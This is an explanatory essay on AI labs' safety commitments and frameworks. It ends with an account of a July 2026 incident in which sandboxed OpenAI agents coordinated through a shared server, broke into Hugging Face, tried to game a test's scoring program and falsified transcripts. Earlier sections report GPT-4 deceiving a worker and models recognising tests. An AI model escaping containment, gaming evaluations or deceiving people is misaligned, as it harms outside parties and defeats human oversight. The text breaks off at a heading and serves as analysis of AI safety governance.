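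The new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released under its own name on 14 March 2023. By its own account, OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch, and more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. It published the results, including unflattering ones, in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. In one test, the model persuaded a hired worker to solve an "I am not a robot" puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

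The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran that test. Its staff examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found early versions ineffective at this. They never had access to the final version and could not train the model further to see what else it might do.

The system card also reports that OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching with less publicity would reduce the effect. OpenAI published that advice along with the model, five weeks after Microsoft's launch had started the publicity. OpenAI probably wouldn't have commissioned the study if it were indifferent to racing, but it released the model without waiting the extra six months.

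The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers only days to test its later models, where it had once allowed months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

### The argument for releasing models gradually

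OpenAI defends these launches against the charge of recklessness by citing a strategy it calls iterative deployment. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced but says it led the company to one of the most important things it has figured out. He argues that people need time to understand each level of AI capability and adapt to it, so releasing a series of gradually stronger models is better than releasing a single very strong one.

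Releasing models is also meant to help the engineers, because millions of users find faults that testers miss. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also argued that delay could be dangerous, because if developers wait while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, whoever resumes can train a far bigger model at once, and the jump will be harder to handle.

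In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became excessively flattering, even praising users' bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. Without the release, the company might have learned much less about the fault. But some of its testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements and early users' reactions looked good.

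The argument about chips is weaker now than when OpenAI made it, because the company is now one of the main buyers. Altman describes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". If a large stock of unused chips makes a later jump dangerous, a company can reduce the danger by buying fewer chips, as well as by releasing models sooner.

The rest of the argument is sound for models whose failures are visible and whose makers can withdraw them, as was the case with flattery. A model that behaved well until it had enough access to do lasting damage would meet neither condition. OpenAI accepted much of this in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), writing that its alignment techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI, that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the techniques therefore "will not scale to superintelligence".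 In a footnote, it added that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

### One measurable promise

On 5 July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team meant to solve the problem of aligning systems more capable than people within four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power, or compute, to have it align stronger systems. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

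*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, May 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%.

The choice of calculation makes a large difference. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year. Three possible readings, all based on what that person told Kahn, would give the team these amounts:

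| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to superintelligence alignment over four years. If it meant 20% every year, it had clearly broken the promise by May 2024. If it meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. And since the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, the alignment team's share would shrink as OpenAI grew. If the pledged compute were spread evenly over the four years, the team would get 5% of the July 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's total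 compute doubled every year, that would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

These readings might protect OpenAI in court, but they do little for its credibility. OpenAI had announced the figure to show how seriously it took the problem, and within a year it was refusing the team's requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name.

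Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were resigning. Three days later Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and found it harder and harder to do its research. OpenAI then told the team's members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. The team had published one notable experiment, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

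Several other safety researchers had left that year, including William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Kokotajlo said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. A week later, Fortune (2024) reported that many of the newcomers had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. People who resign are not a fair sample of a company's staff, but those who stayed had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's shares for criticising the company, or even for acknowledging that the clause existed. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. He said that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would have it changed.

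### The board that dismissed Altman

Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble grew worse after November 2023, though one said it had been there from the start. On 17 November the charity's board, which had legal control of the whole company, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was among those who voted to dismiss him. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats. The Superalignment team was left without the only leader who had enough influence to get it more chips.

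There is less evidence than one might expect that OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023 to slow a company they considered reckless. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after the removal, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the removal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

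Trust does matter to safety, though, because a board can only check what people tell it. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence, for the directors, of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. But Murati had also wanted Altman to stay because she feared the company would fall apart, and Kahn's sources named her among the executives involved in refusing chips to the Superalignment team.

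OpenAI's founders had counted on the board to put the mission first when it conflicted with making money. The board had the legal power it needed, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft had the money and data centres to take them in. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The arrangement failed against people with ordinary abilities and motives. Wei Dai had said something similar about corporations eight months earlier.

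### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the charity. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring that October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the foundation about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

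*OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, objects that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company. The agreement with California required the foundation to add one director who was not on the company's board. The foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. Still, a foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general can enforce their agreements. No outside body had comparable power to enforce the promises OpenAI made before 2025.

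OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement is weak evidence about its intentions, because the new wording is nearly identical to the mission in its 2018 charter. The OpenAI charity has to give its mission in its annual tax filing, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year. The 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it doesn't mention safety. Critics have emphasized the removal, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links it to the restructuring.

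The loss of the charter's promise to stop competing is more serious. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not include it. They say that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company may not consider the promise cancelled. Since 2025, OpenAI's agents have also broken into Hugging Face, and the company has paused some of its own training.

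### Bad faith, pressure or disagreement

A company could have this history because its leaders never meant their promises, because competition made those promises too hard to keep, or because they honestly disagreed with their critics about what safety requires.

The best evidence of bad faith is the testimony of Murati and Sutskever, along with the exit agreements. Two nonprofit watchdogs gathered many similar complaints in "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) described. If Murati's account is accurate, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety check, and no theory of AI risk would excuse that. Even so, the company may have meant its 20% pledge in July 2023 and then preferred other uses for the chips at each quarterly meeting, because it had many millions of ChatGPT users to serve.

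Honest disagreement explains some of what happened in May 2024. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, with more weight on the models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI also said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, by Holmes, took the case for this move seriously while granting that critics had grounds for doubt. The case has merit, since safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more. But if the leaders had decided that the team's work deserved less compute, they could have withdrawn the pledge and explained why. Instead, they left the pledge in place and refused the team's requests for compute.

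Commercial pressure explains most of OpenAI's record. It existed in 2017, before anyone had accused Altman of misleading the board, and it helps explain the for-profit company, the haste over Bing, the staff revolt and the shrinking time for tests. Even Campbell, who testified for Musk's side, conceded that building AGI required a great deal of money. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

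The case therefore supports a narrower charge than Wei Dai's, that one safety-minded organisation raced and its profit cap, board and pledge of computing power did not stop it. All three safeguards relied on people inside the company to act against its commercial interests, and often their own, and no outsider could make them do so. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over how to handle safety, is the closest thing to a test of whether the fault lay mainly with OpenAI's leaders or with competition. A company with more scrupulous leaders should have kept its promises if leadership was the main problem, but would have come under the same strain if competition was.

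## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how safety frameworks changed

Anthropic's main safety promise was to pause if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could make them safe. It made the promise on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and withdrew it 29 months later. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

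### From a dangerous ability to a pause

A safety framework is a series of if-then rules. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses the threshold for any of them needs stronger safeguards. A final rule covers what happens if those safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic (2023) addressed catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program belongs in ASL-1. Anthropic put its Claude 2 in ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse,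 or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

To test for self-copying, Anthropic planned to give a model tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The model would get ten attempts at each task and pass if it succeeded once. Passing half the tasks would trigger the threshold. Anthropic required only one success per task because engineers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often. Even so, such a model has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts at a given task, in which case the test would miss its ability on that task.

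The company also allowed for models improving between tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, and could still grow by half before reaching the dangerous level, which would give staff some time to finish testing.

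An ASL-3 model needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each danger and could not get seriously harmful help from it. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

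The 2023 policy left Anthropic little room to use competition as an excuse. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But in a footnote on how to measure risk, it excluded other companies' models from the background level of risk. Anthropic wrote that even if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own model to do so.

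### The third level in use

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and published its shortfalls, which are still on its RSP page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, which was probably true of the models of 2024. Still, the margin made it safe to keep training between tests. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced it with informal estimates and extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six.

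In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups. The same revision described some dangers beyond ASL-3, including help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but Anthropic no longer had to prepare tests for them by a fixed point.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and, as a precaution, applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule that out.

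Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change about insiders in its changelog. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was that many users would find a jailbreak, a way of talking the model past its safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to this danger. That is plausible for weapons made by amateurs. But Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, which invites suspicion, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had changed its view of the risk or had found the old standard too hard.

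On the whole, the framework worked at this level. It gave Anthropic a reason to build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, before the company had proof that it needed them. The safeguards were ready in time, so the release did not test whether the company would pause. But Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document.

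### What happened to the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It split the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The promise to pause now depended on what competitors were doing.

| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do | Allowance for rivals |
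|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | May lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | No duty to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards |
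| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit | The same |

The 2025 wording comes from the summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The allowance for rivals had been in a footnote since October 2024, so the promise had a large exception well before 2026, and Version 3.0 made that exception the normal case.

Suppose Anthropic and a competitor with poor safeguards are both about to build a model that could double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. Yet a promise to pause would matter most in a close race against a careless rival, and such a race is likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's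 *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The article reports the company's decision to delay its next training run voluntarily.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models or influence the rest of the industry. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

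This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already knew about competition when it promised to pause in 2023. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would replace it in the lead, and every company in a race can believe that about itself.

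Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that some of them now considered all the labs' safety commitments worthless, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, later listed the change among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei answered by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepted that these were sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

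Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on the terms of its 2023 policy, which the board could amend after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run. Anthropic followed a procedure of that kind, announced the change and gave its reasons, which was better than how OpenAI handled its pledge of 20% of its computing power. However, a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping becomes expensive, and the people who would bear the expense could rewrite this one. The comparison with OpenAI also suggests that competition weakens such promises more than bad leadership does, because Anthropic's leaders gave way for a reason they stated openly.

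In exchange, version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, an outside review of it. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. One was to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company has also replaced its fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This resembles a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such an argument can address dangers nobody listed in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to show that a company has failed to make one than to show that it has left out a listed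 safeguard.

These choices matter beyond Anthropic because lawmakers have borrowed from the safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to those frameworks.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the company's warning that a model able to improve itself could produce gains that "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The April 2025 version of the framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm even before release if someone stole it or it acted on its own.

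In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

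OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September Astra became the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical cyber level, and two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

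These actions match the framework only in part. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue, whereas the 2025 text called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. If the strengthened controls were that standard, OpenAI complied, but it both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI also announced the designation when Astra was nearly ready to ship, which is awkward because a company has to learn how dangerous a model is during development to protect it during development. The restrictions on release fit the framework better, since they keep the most dangerous abilities from most users.

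The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public would then at least know that the rules had changed. Still, if each company may relax its rules when another does, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

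### Thresholds above human ability

A test can't show that a model lacks an ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, the testers know it has that ability, even if they don't understand how it got in. If it fails, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what these models can do. Safety frameworks depend on such limits, because a company that wants to continue without stronger safeguards has to argue that its model is still below the threshold.

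This argument becomes harder to make as models approach and pass human experts. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August the company's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer showed how much further their abilities went. Testers then need harder tasks and a way to mark them. Marking is easy enough for hacking tasks, but experts may need months to find out whether a research idea was any good.

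For research, Anthropic responded by measuring the overall speed of progress instead of relying on single tasks. Under version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort times the square root of computing power. If AI doubles the research effort and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. To double the speed, AI would have to quadruple the research effort.

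Such a measure can work above human level, since one can time a runner without being able to keep up, but the readings are imprecise and arrive late. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center, saw the unredacted report and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had crossed it, according to thezvi's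 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In its wider investigation, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, so it is unclear whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic also revised its rules four times between April and July, bringing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American investors, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a system card stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be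 true, since the policy lets the company act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes. Acting on expectations makes sense, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Eight days earlier, the company had admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

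The May 2025 wording would have barred Anthropic from training or deploying such a model unless it could show that it had adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to keep detailed records of its AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models, carry out ambitious security research, and examine its models' alignment more systematically. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic warned in the same filing that, as Claude does more of the work, parts of it may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control, and those are the parts where relying on AI to read the records is least certain to work.

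### Models that recognise tests

All these thresholds assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. But Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests, and that testers should consider whether a model could systematically undermine the test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This result matters more than the remarks because it suggests that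 the suspicion was partly responsible for the good behaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed among the limits of its assessment that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

When a model recognises a test, its results become weaker evidence. It might do worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities and so stay below a threshold, or it might behave better than usual on a test of its conduct. Recognising a test does not prove that the model is deceiving anyone, because many tests are obviously artificial and a model may treat them as puzzles without trying to hide anything.

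Testers can respond by building tests from real work, studying the model's internal workings, and watching what it does after release. Each of these helps as long as the testers are better at disguising a test than the model is at recognizing it. After that, they increasingly need other AI models to design the tests and interpret the results. Anthropic recommends that, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts across the industry consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. Its August 2026 risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes the staff missed, but it can't count as independent evidence that Claude is safe.

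## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and OpenAI's response

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself risky, because a company can only measure what the model can do by letting it try. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it never meant to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of these agents went beyond their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, from 11 to 13 July.

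OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructed what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

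### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble began on 8 May, during a training run, when OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent persisted and tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software to all the agents. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note on that server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May some were reaching the internet with help from what they had read there.

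Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. So people at OpenAI had seen the essential behaviour more than six weeks before the attack.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had already taken control of the server on 26 June, and they kept control until their heavy traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the extent of the intrusion, took the server offline, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses fixed, and reported the flaw to the server's maker.

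The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were on the internet again, and by the end of 8 July they had a new message board. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of those machines.

OpenAI says that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. News of the United crew's near miss in 1974 also failed to reach the people who needed it. But a missed warning can do more damage in AI than in aviation, because the system may still be learning. The experimental model was in training while its agents had access to the board and the internet, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. Staff overlooked this behaviour in May, and by July the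 company was testing a model that had practised it.

### About 1,200 agents on one message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, roughly ten a minute. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% quickly joined in.

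Many of these agents had been given tasks that nobody could complete. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing mark anyway. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

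The agents cooperated extensively, whereas much ordinary security relies on human conspirators distrusting one another and quarrelling over their shares. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed work further down. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group.

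Wijk and colleagues could not read most of the evidence themselves. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

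OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators took no payment and say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account of the message board is therefore fairly trustworthy, but outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and decided. In an aviation investigation, the NTSB would choose its own questions. METR has since asked for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

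### What the safeguards took for granted

OpenAI did not spell out most of the assumptions in this table, but they follow from how it set up and ran the tests.

| Safeguard | What it assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each agent | Agents work alone, so it is enough to contain them one by one | About 1,200 communicated through a server they shared |
| No direct internet access, and one shared server for software | Agents will use the server only for its purpose and will not find unknown flaws in it | Agents got past this in May, June and July |
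| Alarms that staff investigate | Intruders are slow enough for people to investigate before acting | The alarms worked, but staff let the test continue in June and took hours to stop it on 19 July |
| Repairs to the server on 5 and 6 July | Agents will not soon find another way out | They found one within about two days |
| Programs that check agents' written reasoning | The agents most in need of checking are those that help staff write code | The checks did not cover these tests |
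| Filters, safety instructions and automatic review, as in OpenAI's products | The sandbox will hold, so a test can do without them | OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full ability |

The assumption about speed failed most clearly on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after an alarm went off at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. Stopping a human intruder in an afternoon might be a decent response, but OpenAI now advises other organisations not to assume that attackers have "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". Conjecture had warned in 2023 that laws rest on a tacit assumption of such limits.

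Still, an ordinary security department could have prevented much of this. OpenAI gave many agents the same login details for the server. Staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, and the company restarted testing two days after discovering a serious compromise. OpenAI didn't need a theory of superhuman AI to avoid these mistakes. They are the kind of failure Wei Dai had in mind, where people know roughly what precautions to take but don't take them.

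OpenAI points out that its customers' agents run under stricter controls. In experiments after the breach, agents with the instructions and tools used in its products were more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven, which might have been too few to succeed because the agents relied on each other's discoveries. But a company that wants to find out the most its models can do has to remove some of these controls, so the test environment needs to be more secure than the product.

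### Who noticed, and the Medicare portal

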